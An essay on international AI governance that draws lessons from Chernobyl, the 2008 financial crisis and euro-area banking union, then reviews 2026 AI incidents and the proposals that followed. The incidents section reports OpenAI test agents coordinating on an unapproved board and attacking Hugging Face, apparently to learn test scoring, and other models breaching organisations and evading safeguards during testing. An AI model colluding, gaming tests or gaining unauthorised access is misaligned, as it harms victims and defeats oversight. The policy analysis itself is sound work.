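On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. Moscow took two days to notify the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency. By then western European governments were measuring high radiation in their own countries, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a briefing by the US Congress's audit office.

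In May the IAEA's board called government experts to Vienna to write two treaties. Experts from 62 countries worked from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both treaties on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later. The Convention on Assistance followed in February 1987. Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's official history, calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

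From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried and failed to persuade other countries to negotiate a treaty on emergency help after a nuclear accident. Chatham House attributes the deadlock to Cold War tensions, while GAO found that many countries thought such a treaty would intrude on matters they regarded as their own, such as nuclear regulation. Chernobyl changed their minds, and by then most of the treaty text already existed. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985, and in 1986 its board told the experts to build them into the treaties.

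An earlier accident, the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, had much less effect on international supervision. The damage stayed within the United States. American operators founded their own safety body, and western countries moved faster on a system for reporting incidents to one another. But the American campaign for an international treaty that followed the accident failed, apparently because foreign governments would not agree to one until an accident reached their own territory.

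The accident also made the Soviet government more open, at least for a while. In late August 1986, although no treaty required it, Soviet experts met foreign colleagues in Vienna and spoke frankly about most of the reactor's design defects and operating failures, though they tended to blame the operators more than the system.

### How little the treaties asked

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to immediately tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected about an accident that could send radioactive material across a border. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. Governments can limit their commitments in several ways, such as refusing to be bound by the procedures for settling disputes or supplying information in confidence.

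The treaty applies only if a release could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, a phrase its drafters chose not to define. France and Italy complained that the country with the accident could decide that its own release was insignificant, which might allow the same delay as in 1986. The United States replied that a fixed threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data, and that a definition could discourage prompt reporting.

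Governments also kept their most sensitive facilities out of the treaty. The five nuclear-armed states did not want to have to reveal military information about minor weapons accidents, so the treaty doesn't cover such accidents. All five then promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* was no more demanding. It requires states to list the experts and equipment they could offer, but when another country asks for help, each state decides whether to give it and on what terms.

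These promises were useful, and 136 states and organisations have now joined the notification treaty, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. But the promises apply only after an accident, and a government gives up very little by promising to warn its neighbours.

### The inspectors that governments refused

IAEA experts had never inspected the reactor at Chernobyl. After the accident, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed compulsory safety standards, with international inspectors to check compliance. Austria and West Germany suggested modeling the checks on the IAEA's inspections of nuclear material or its voluntary visits to power plants. Of the ideas proposed then, this was the closest to a joint testing center, because an international body would have examined the technology itself.

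More than 170 experts from 48 countries met in November 1986, partly to consider whether some of the IAEA's standards could become binding. Many members, including the United States, thought that compulsory standards and inspections would infringe national sovereignty and be expensive, impractical and of doubtful benefit. The Americans also feared that common rules would be set at the "lowest common denominator". Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, believed that some standards could become binding minimum rules, but nobody made a specific proposal. The members refused international inspection within a year of Chernobyl, when support for it should have been strongest.

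The IAEA's founders expected it to supply much of the world's nuclear material, attach safety conditions, and send inspectors to check them. That supply role never developed, and in 1976 the agency's board dropped safety inspections and made advice its main job. To bring inspections back after Chernobyl in 1986, the board would have had to reverse that decision.

Voluntary review did grow. IAEA teams of foreign experts visit power plants at a government's invitation, stay about three weeks, and report confidentially to their hosts. Governments requested six of these visits in 1986, eleven in 1989, and then five to seven a year. By the end of 1995 the teams had reviewed 69 plants in 28 countries, including all but three of the IAEA members with working power reactors. The teams had no power over the plants, but Fischer judged them generally influential and effective.

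National AI institutes could adopt this practice without much difficulty. A government could invite testers from other institutes to review how its own institute had evaluated a model, and keep their report private. That would provide some of the outside checking that a joint center would offer, although the visitors would see only what the host and the developer allowed.

### The operators' own association

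On 15 May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They took many of its programmes from the body that American operators had set up after Three Mile Island, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Operators exchange reports of what went wrong and visit one another's plants for peer reviews, the first of which took place in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, according to WANO's *Our history*. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an industry account, says WANO now includes every operator of a nuclear power plant, a total of 115 operators in 34 countries.

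WANO is the obvious precedent for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Nuclear plant operators believed that an accident at one plant would damage them all, and most of them did not compete for the same customers. AI developers have a weaker incentive to help one another, because a customer who loses faith in one company's model can switch to another the same day. National regulators also backed WANO in most member countries, while the planned AI body would work without government oversight.

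Nuclear companies were once as protective of their information as AI companies are now. The IAEA tried for years to set up a worldwide incident reporting system but met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential or commercially sensitive. Records showing that a reactor design was accident-prone would have embarrassed its manufacturer. A group of western countries started a system first, the Three Mile Island accident gave it momentum, and the IAEA opened it to its own members in 1983. By April 1997 the database held 2,522 reports. The reports were not public, which probably made manufacturers more willing to accept them.

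### A safety treaty after eight years

The IAEA's staff had wanted a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves since the 1960s. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed one at a conference in September 1991, and diplomats adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. The United States still had not ratified it by April 1997.

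The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) makes each state responsible for the safety of nuclear plants on its territory. Each state must have a regulator with enough authority, money and staff, and must separate it from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The regulator licenses and inspects the plants. If an old plant is unsafe and its operator cannot improve it, the government should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, though it may consider the country's energy needs.

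The other parties check this through peer review. At least every three years, each government reports on what it has done, and the others read the report and ask questions. Blix told the diplomats that these meetings would verify that states kept their obligations, while NTI, a nuclear security organisation, says the treaty has no verification provisions. They disagree partly about what counts as verification, since reviewers can challenge a government's report but have no right to visit the plant to check it. The parties scheduled the first review meeting for April 1999, 13 years after the accident.

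A treaty on this model would change AI testing considerably in some countries. The United States would need to give CAISI a firm basis in law, adequate funding and independence from officials whose job is to promote American AI. Britain would have to give somebody the power to license models. Each of these changes would strengthen a national institute, so a safety convention for AI could make a joint testing center less likely. Every member would have its own competent tester and little reason to pay for another.

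### The Financial Stability Board

The financial crisis of 2008 followed a similar course. Banks had lent to one another across borders, so losses in one country threatened banks in many others, but each national supervisor mainly watched its own country's banks. In April 2009, less than seven months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board. Britain has since planned an AI agreement through the G20.

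The leaders could move so fast because they were expanding an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum. Finance ministers and central bankers of the G7, a smaller group of rich countries, had set it up in 1999. The G20 renamed it the Financial Stability Board, widened its mandate and admitted Spain, the European Commission and the G20 members that had not yet joined, according to the BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009). The G20 also gave the board a full-time secretary general and a larger secretariat in Basel.

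Members of the Financial Stability Board promised to apply international financial standards, including 12 key ones, and to undergo regular peer reviews. The reviewers would use, among other evidence, public assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (Financial Stability Board, 2009). Unlike the nuclear treaty's reviewers, they do not depend entirely on what a government writes about itself.

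Under its original charter, the Financial Stability Board's job is to coordinate national financial authorities. It does not license, inspect or close banks, and each country kept its own supervisors.

At Cannes in 2011, the G20 asked for the Financial Stability Board to have more resources and a lasting organisational basis, according to the board's *History of the FSB*. The board's members revised its charter in 2012 but did not create a global bank supervisor.

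Part of the reason is that in 2008 governments mostly rescued their own banks with their own taxpayers' money, and a government that pays for bank failures wants to decide how its banks are run.

Like the old Financial Stability Forum, the Network is a group of national officials who share information. After an AI disaster, leaders could agree at a single summit to strengthen it as the G20 strengthened the Forum, by adding members, a permanent staff and compulsory peer review. It would still be a network, and each government would still do its own testing.

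### Why the euro area went further

By 2012 several euro-area governments and their banks were weakening each other. Governments borrowed heavily to rescue their banks, and investors began to doubt that the governments could repay. The banks held much of their own governments' debt, so they lost money and needed more help. Spain was planning to borrow up to €100 billion to rescue its banks.

The leaders of the 17 euro countries met in Brussels on 28 June and reached a deal early the next morning, after strong pressure from Italy and Spain, according to the EPC's *Post Summit Analysis* (2012). They wanted their common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, to put money directly into banks so that the debt would no longer fall on the bank's home government. Under the Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012), the fund "could" do this only once the euro area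 had an effective single supervisor involving the European Central Bank (ECB).

Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had insisted on this order. *Europe's Banking Union*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that she would not accept shared funding without "control". Her reasoning can be illustrated with a hypothetical €100 billion rescue. A country that provided a quarter of the money could lose €25 billion because another country's supervisor overlooked bad loans. That supervisor would also have less reason to be strict once foreigners shared the bill. The countries that needed the money accepted outside supervision to get it, which gave the countries that would supply the money a say over the banks.

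The other reason was that an article of the EU's founding treaties already allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks without a new treaty. The ECB also had staff, a budget and a reputation, and it worked within the legal order that the AI Office later relied on. Even with these advantages, it did not begin supervising banks until November 2014, 28 months after the summit.

The Network's members have no common fund to pay for damage caused by AI models. If they did, contributors would have a direct financial reason to want a say in how every member tested its models. Access to models might work in a similar way. A country that wanted a powerful American model could accept joint testing as a condition of access, but the US government would have to want joint testing, and in 2026 it asked developers for bilateral privileges instead.

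### What came quickly, slowly and not at all

The three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they have a good deal in common.

| Shock | Agreed under pressure | Took years | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on notification and assistance | Operators' association (3 years), safety treaty (8 years, 10 to take effect) | International licensing or compulsory inspection |
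| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | A firmer organisational basis | A world bank supervisor |
| Euro-area crisis, 2012 summit | Decision to share a supervisor | Supervision by the ECB (28 months) | One supervisor for the whole EU |

Governments moved fastest where they could enlarge an existing body or turn existing guidelines into a treaty. Chatham House similarly concludes that crises produce better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. Governments also moved fastest on duties that apply after an accident, while rules about how a country runs its own plants or banks took longer. Outside supervisors came only with shared money and a shared legal order. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, which considers nuclear history as a guide to AI, adds that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, not the most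 foolproof ones.

These cases also make disasters seem more likely to produce international institutions than they are, because people study Chernobyl and the 2008 crash partly for the institutions that followed. Chatham House itself includes a counterexample, the disjointed global response to Covid-19. Three Mile Island is another. The Option Space, a blog on AI policy, lists conditions under which disasters have led to treaties, including an established body to draft them, a clear cause, harm in several countries and a ready solution. It says AI incidents probably would not meet them.

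### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Researchers often draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that do so. But four differences between nuclear technology and AI matter for testing.

In late 1986, 26 IAEA members had working nuclear plants, and any of them could have been the source of an accident or its victim, so a duty to warn the neighbours was a fair exchange. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so an AI treaty would put most of the duties on those two governments and give most of the benefits to others. It might be easier to negotiate, since two governments could settle the main points, but both have less reason to agree than the nuclear states had. Nuclear power was also concentrated, in that about half a dozen countries supplied reactors to the rest and did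 most of the safety research, and even they left the IAEA with only an advisory role.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. A power reactor runs for decades, so a safety treaty that took eight years still covered many of the plants that had worried people in 1986. AI developers replace their leading models within months. A treaty that took eight years from the Bletchley summit would arrive in late 2031, and any test written into it today would be out of date by then. The 1994 convention partly addressed this problem by setting out general principles and leaving detailed guidance outside the treaty, where experts could update it.

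No agreed unit measures the danger of an AI model. Radiation has physical units, but after Chernobyl governments set such different limits for food that one country could reject strawberries that another considered safe. The United Nations' food standards body recommended common limits only in 1989. The IAEA began a trial of its seven-level scale for nuclear accidents in 1990, and 59 countries used it by mid-1997. Banks' losses eventually show up in their accounts, whereas the American and British hacking tests of 2024 ranked the same AI models differently. A treaty that required governments to report "dangerous" models would therefore face a much stronger version of the objection that France and Italy raised in 1986.

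Finally, Moscow could not hide Chernobyl because the fallout set off alarms abroad. An AI model that helps someone plan an attack produces no fallout for other countries to detect. The evidence may exist only in the developer's records, and foreign governments might never learn a model was involved unless the company or its home government told them.

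## The AI incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed that an attacker had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a large group of its own AI agents. Other break-ins became public in the following months. These incidents are the first test of Chatham House's prediction that governments will probably need a significant disruption before they agree on how to govern AI.

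### What happened

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face attack in August. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone. Instead, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored.

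According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta's models had also hacked other organisations during testing.

In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN General Assembly that OpenAI's agents had hacked the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge University, objected to calling this a case of a "rogue agent" and, according to the Armenian site mitk.am, considered it simply a cybercrime against a state. Governments will want better tests and containment if an agent escaped by accident, but they may turn to their existing police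 and courts if a company's product committed a crime.

In late November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The government is treating the attack as AI-enabled, but investigators have not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

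Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown. Some of the rise may have come from organisations becoming more alert to AI and more willing to report such attacks.

These incidents did far less damage than Chernobyl or the 2008 financial crisis, and none is known to have killed anyone, but some crossed borders. If Albanese was right, agents built by an American company caused Australians to lose private data, and the Australian government had no authority over that company's tests.

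Testing by a joint center might not have prevented the summer's break-ins. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and Anthropic's models also breached their three victims during tests. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release, after the developer has run many tests. A joint center would also run hacking tests on the strongest models, so models could escape from it too, and an escape would embarrass all its members.

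A joint testing center could still have told governments which models were capable enough to need stricter containment. It might also help more with attacks like the one on the British ministry, if the attackers turn out to have used a model that was already on sale. But the summer's incidents were a better argument for containing models during tests, placing evaluators inside the companies, and warning victims promptly than for a center. Most of the proposals that followed called for measures like these.

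### What the companies and Washington promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In November Amodei published a second part, with principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

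An embedded evaluator could see a model while the company is still training and testing it, which is when the summer's break-ins happened. The evaluator would also see how well the company contains its models, which outsiders cannot learn by querying a finished product.

Embedding evaluators in companies also strengthens the case for a shared tester. As a hypothetical example, suppose a useful team has four people and five developers accept one team each. A joint center would need 20 people. Ten governments that each wanted their own team in every company would need 200 in total, and each developer would have 40 foreign and domestic officials reading its internal messages, which no developer would accept. A single team reporting to ten governments is conceivable, but no government has publicly proposed one, and the companies' pledges let the companies choose their evaluators.

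On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's current term for AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and the government has no formal way to enforce it. Other governments have no part in it and will have no right to read the auditors' findings, though foreign customers may benefit if the auditors are strict, since each company will probably run the same controls everywhere.

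Britain moved its institute closer to the prime minister in the same months. When Burnham took office in July, his government put UK AISI under the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The move came with the change of prime minister and probably had little to do with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had only just traced to its agents. In November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Both changes give ministers more control over a national body.

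### Agreements between two governments

The United States and China were already talking about AI before the July attack. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, written in the summer, MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to lead the dialogue that Trump and Xi Jinping had recently renewed. The experts would compare testing protocols, ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and methods of reducing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the talks should require no binding commitments and should exclude disputes over export controls and access to American models. If the exchange went well, it could grow into a wider network of officials, which they wanted to focus on technical risks and not on global regulation.

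The United States and China settled on something narrower, a channel for AI incidents. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. After Trump and Xi met, Washington announced the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel would let one government warn the other about an escaped agent or ask whether an attack was deliberate. This is valuable because a victim cannot easily tell a runaway agent from an intelligence service. The channel would pool incident reports but would not change where testing is done.

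China wants more than that, at least in public. In September a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports this alongside American efforts to keep advanced chips from China. A testing center that included both countries would give Chinese officials some of the access Washington is trying to deny them.

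The United States has cooperated with allies mostly on supply chains and defence. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that they agreed to protect the technologies and infrastructure on which AI depends. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. Six of the ten signatories belong to the Network, so this group could become a place to exchange test results, but its purpose so far is to keep sensitive technology away from "hostile actors". China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive groupings.

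Britain and the United States also arranged for their defence departments to deliver AI tools together, as The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported on 22 September. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House was keeping British testers from seeing a new model on time, even though it was willing to build military systems with Britain. The block ended in October.

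### The call from 20 countries

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains the appeal by the incidents. The leaders wrote that capable systems had recently circumvented safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three demands:

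- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".
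- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

Twenty-two people signed at first, but they represented 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Newspapers put the number of countries at 21 or 22. The countries were Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent.

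The list of signatories is close to what one would expect from the economic case for a joint center. States without access to unreleased models have the least to lose from pooling it, and most of the signatories had none. The American and British governments, the two with regular access to unreleased American models, both stayed out. Germany, Canada and Singapore have more technical capacity than the other signatories, but none of them can offer the others an early look at a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

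The signatories came nearer to asking for a common tester than any group of leaders had before. They demanded that all regions have access to trusted evaluation, which would be hard to achieve with national institutes alone because Moldova or Iceland is unlikely to build a good one. But they did not say whether a shared laboratory, a foreign institute or a private firm should do the evaluation, or who would pay for it. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

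The Call is not binding. It created no agency, defined no threshold, and left the details to later negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it.

Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, attacked the whole approach in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. In his view, politicians were losing control of the firms more than of the technology. He said the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

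Spielkamp is right that an agreement would take a long time, and people would quickly take the threat of prison seriously. But his remedy depends on two governments, one of which had just promised the industry light regulation. It also does little for Australia, which would find it hard to prosecute an American company. For a country in that position, an international body might be the best available option even if it is slow.

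About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a more specific proposal on 13 October. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant incidents, which should eventually be public. Until governments agreed on such a body, the scientists wanted organisations that develop or test these models to isolate them from outside networks and accept independent oversight. They thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

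Their letter fits the events of the summer better than any of the official texts because it deals with what went wrong. It would not create a joint testing center, but it would help one, since states would already have agreed on how to contain a model, an awkward question for any shared laboratory. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not a sign that AI threatens humanity's existence. That view is compatible with the letter's main request, because engineers usually respond to repeated failures by adopting a common standard. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

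### The Paris Call

France had not signed the September text, but it called a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days later. Amodei told the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed common norms for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a system for reporting serious incidents, and evaluations that would let states see what frontier models can do and check one another's promises. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), which reports his speech, suggests that the absent governments might want to launch their own text rather than just sign someone else's.

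Emmanuel Macron met with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, partly by video. He claimed afterwards to have commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developer responsibility, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but are not on that list. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative.

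The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) went further on testing than the leaders had in September. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework will draw on the Network's work and focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that they agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

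The repository would do part of a joint testing center's job by letting every government, including those with no testers of their own, read the same results. Its value will depend on who decides what is sensitive. A report that a model answers school chemistry questions well would be safe to share but useless. Other governments would most need to know if a model had helped a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, and the tester would withhold that finding. The institutes have already left much milder findings out of their published exercises, such as which of two public models refused harmful requests more often.

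OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the ten companies that signed the Paris Call. They promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. OpenAI and Anthropic made their promise about testing to a group of governments that did not include their own, which is weak evidence against the idea that developers will deal with only one government at a time. But the promise required little change from them, since both were already admitting outside evaluators, and critics doubted that anybody could hold them to it. The French safety organisation CeSIA said that the Call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

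Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, explained her position more fully than most. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that she supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risks, mentioned the Japanese institute's expertise, and stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Libnanews also found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Most of the Network's members could have said the same as Takaichi, since her position is a fair summary of how the Network already works.

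### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan depends on the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham announced in September that he would seek a global agreement on AI there. He argued that Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, together with UK AISI's expertise, made it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In his UN speech he promised "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*).

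On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact, after the city where the leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. He set out four safeguards. People should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents. Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks. AI should benefit the public, for example in medicine.

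Burnham based his warning on a letter from UK AISI. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit. UK AISI is to propose international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, so that other governments have something concrete to discuss when Britain takes over.

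This means a national institute writes the first draft, as the American institute did for the Network's guide to automated tests. The arrangement is quick, and nobody else has comparable experience with unreleased models, but other governments may see it as Britain writing the rules. Such standards could require testers in every country to use the same methods without requiring them to work together.

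Earlier in September, at an American-hosted meeting in North Carolina, every G20 member had endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text. The principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, to regulate sector by sector, and to weigh the cost of delaying useful products. Eastland quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, telling reporters there, nearly two months after the Hugging Face break-in, that governments should regulate actual harm and not hypothetical harm. G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at the Miami summit, just as Burnham began asking them for something stronger.

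Within weeks, Australia, Canada and Germany endorsed the Carolina Principles as G20 members and then, in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, supported exploring a new international institution. The two positions are technically compatible, because an institution can set standards without being a regulator. But if governments can endorse both so easily, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would fund. The Carolina Principles encourage governments to work with industry on vetting new technology, and Burnham could build on that clause without an open fight with Washington.

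Politico's analysis of the plan, which enikos.gr summarised on 4 December, cites American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies as difficulties. The timetable is also tight. Burnham hopes to do for AI what the G20 did for financial regulation in 2009 under Gordon Brown's chairmanship, but the G20 could then enlarge an existing forum. Enlarging the Network to include the whole G20 would bring in China and Russia, and the United States will not share test results with them. That may be why enikos.gr describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing".

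Britain could lead such a coalition without the United States, but its recent behaviour suggests it is reluctant to. A person familiar with the government's thinking said in September that it wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House, according to mitk.am. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. Britain then joined Macron's meeting without signing his text, and six days later signed the American declaration in San Francisco.

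### What the proposals would pool

The table groups the main proposals by what governments would share under each. "Verification" means that someone other than the developer checks whether the developer keeps its promises.

| Proposal | Standards | Incident reports | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, OpenAI) | No | No | Inside each company, by evaluators it accepts | No |
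| White House accord | No | No | By auditors that each company hires | No |
| US-China dialogue | No | Yes, through a channel between the two | No | No |
| Finnish and Norwegian Call | Yes | Yes | To explore, through a new institution | Wider access to evaluation, with no shared tester |
| Scientists' letter | Yes, on containment | Yes, in a registry | Yes, independent oversight | No |
| Paris Call | Yes | Yes | By qualified independent experts | Non-sensitive results only |
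| Manchester Compact | Yes | Yes, by developers | By independent experts | No |

Incident reports and standards appear most often, and they are also the easiest things to share. A promise to warn other governments, like the one made after Chernobyl, requires almost nothing until something goes wrong, and agreeing on standards takes some meetings. A shared testing center would need an annual budget and permission to examine the models.

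Common rules on verification are the most ambitious part. They could lead towards joint testing, because a body that has to check a developer's claims will eventually want to run the model itself. They could just as well lead to accredited private auditors, which several companies have already accepted, and a joint center would then lose one of its main purposes.

### What states have offered

The incidents increased the demand for common rules. The leaders who signed the September Call cited them, as did the scientists. But governments had already asked for several of the same measures. In April, Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, planned work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June, G7 leaders discussed sharing incident reports, according to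 Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. At a United Nations dialogue in July, Costa Rica proposed compatible incident reporting and steps towards mutual recognition of tests.

The incidents seem to have brought officials' existing ideas to heads of government more than they created new ones. After Chernobyl, diplomats similarly turned old guidelines into treaties within five months. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, however, governments had adopted no binding text on AI incidents.

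Other events may also have added to support for an international institution. In the same months, the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, blocked British testers, and heard AI executives call for a slower pace. A Dutch or Canadian minister who wanted an international institution in September also had reasons unrelated to escaped agents.

No government has publicly offered money, staff or model access for joint testing. Burnham came closest when he told Macron's meeting that UK AISI's expertise was available, and repeated in November that it could help evaluate companies' models. He was offering a national service under British management, and the offer did not include access to the models, which Britain itself has only if the companies agree.

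CAISI costs the United States about $10 million a year. The 20 countries behind the September Call could fund a joint team of the same size for about $500,000 each, less than many of them spend on a single embassy. Their leaders instead asked the UN's 193 members to explore creating an institution, which is a much slower way to begin.

Governments built national AI safety institutes instead of a joint international testing center partly because they were competing for leadership. Between September and November, four governments or pairs of governments each launched their own text, and the Network's members split among them. The table covers the three texts that had lists of signatories.

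| Network member | Finnish and Norwegian Call, September | Paris Call, November | San Francisco declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | No, but attended | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No |
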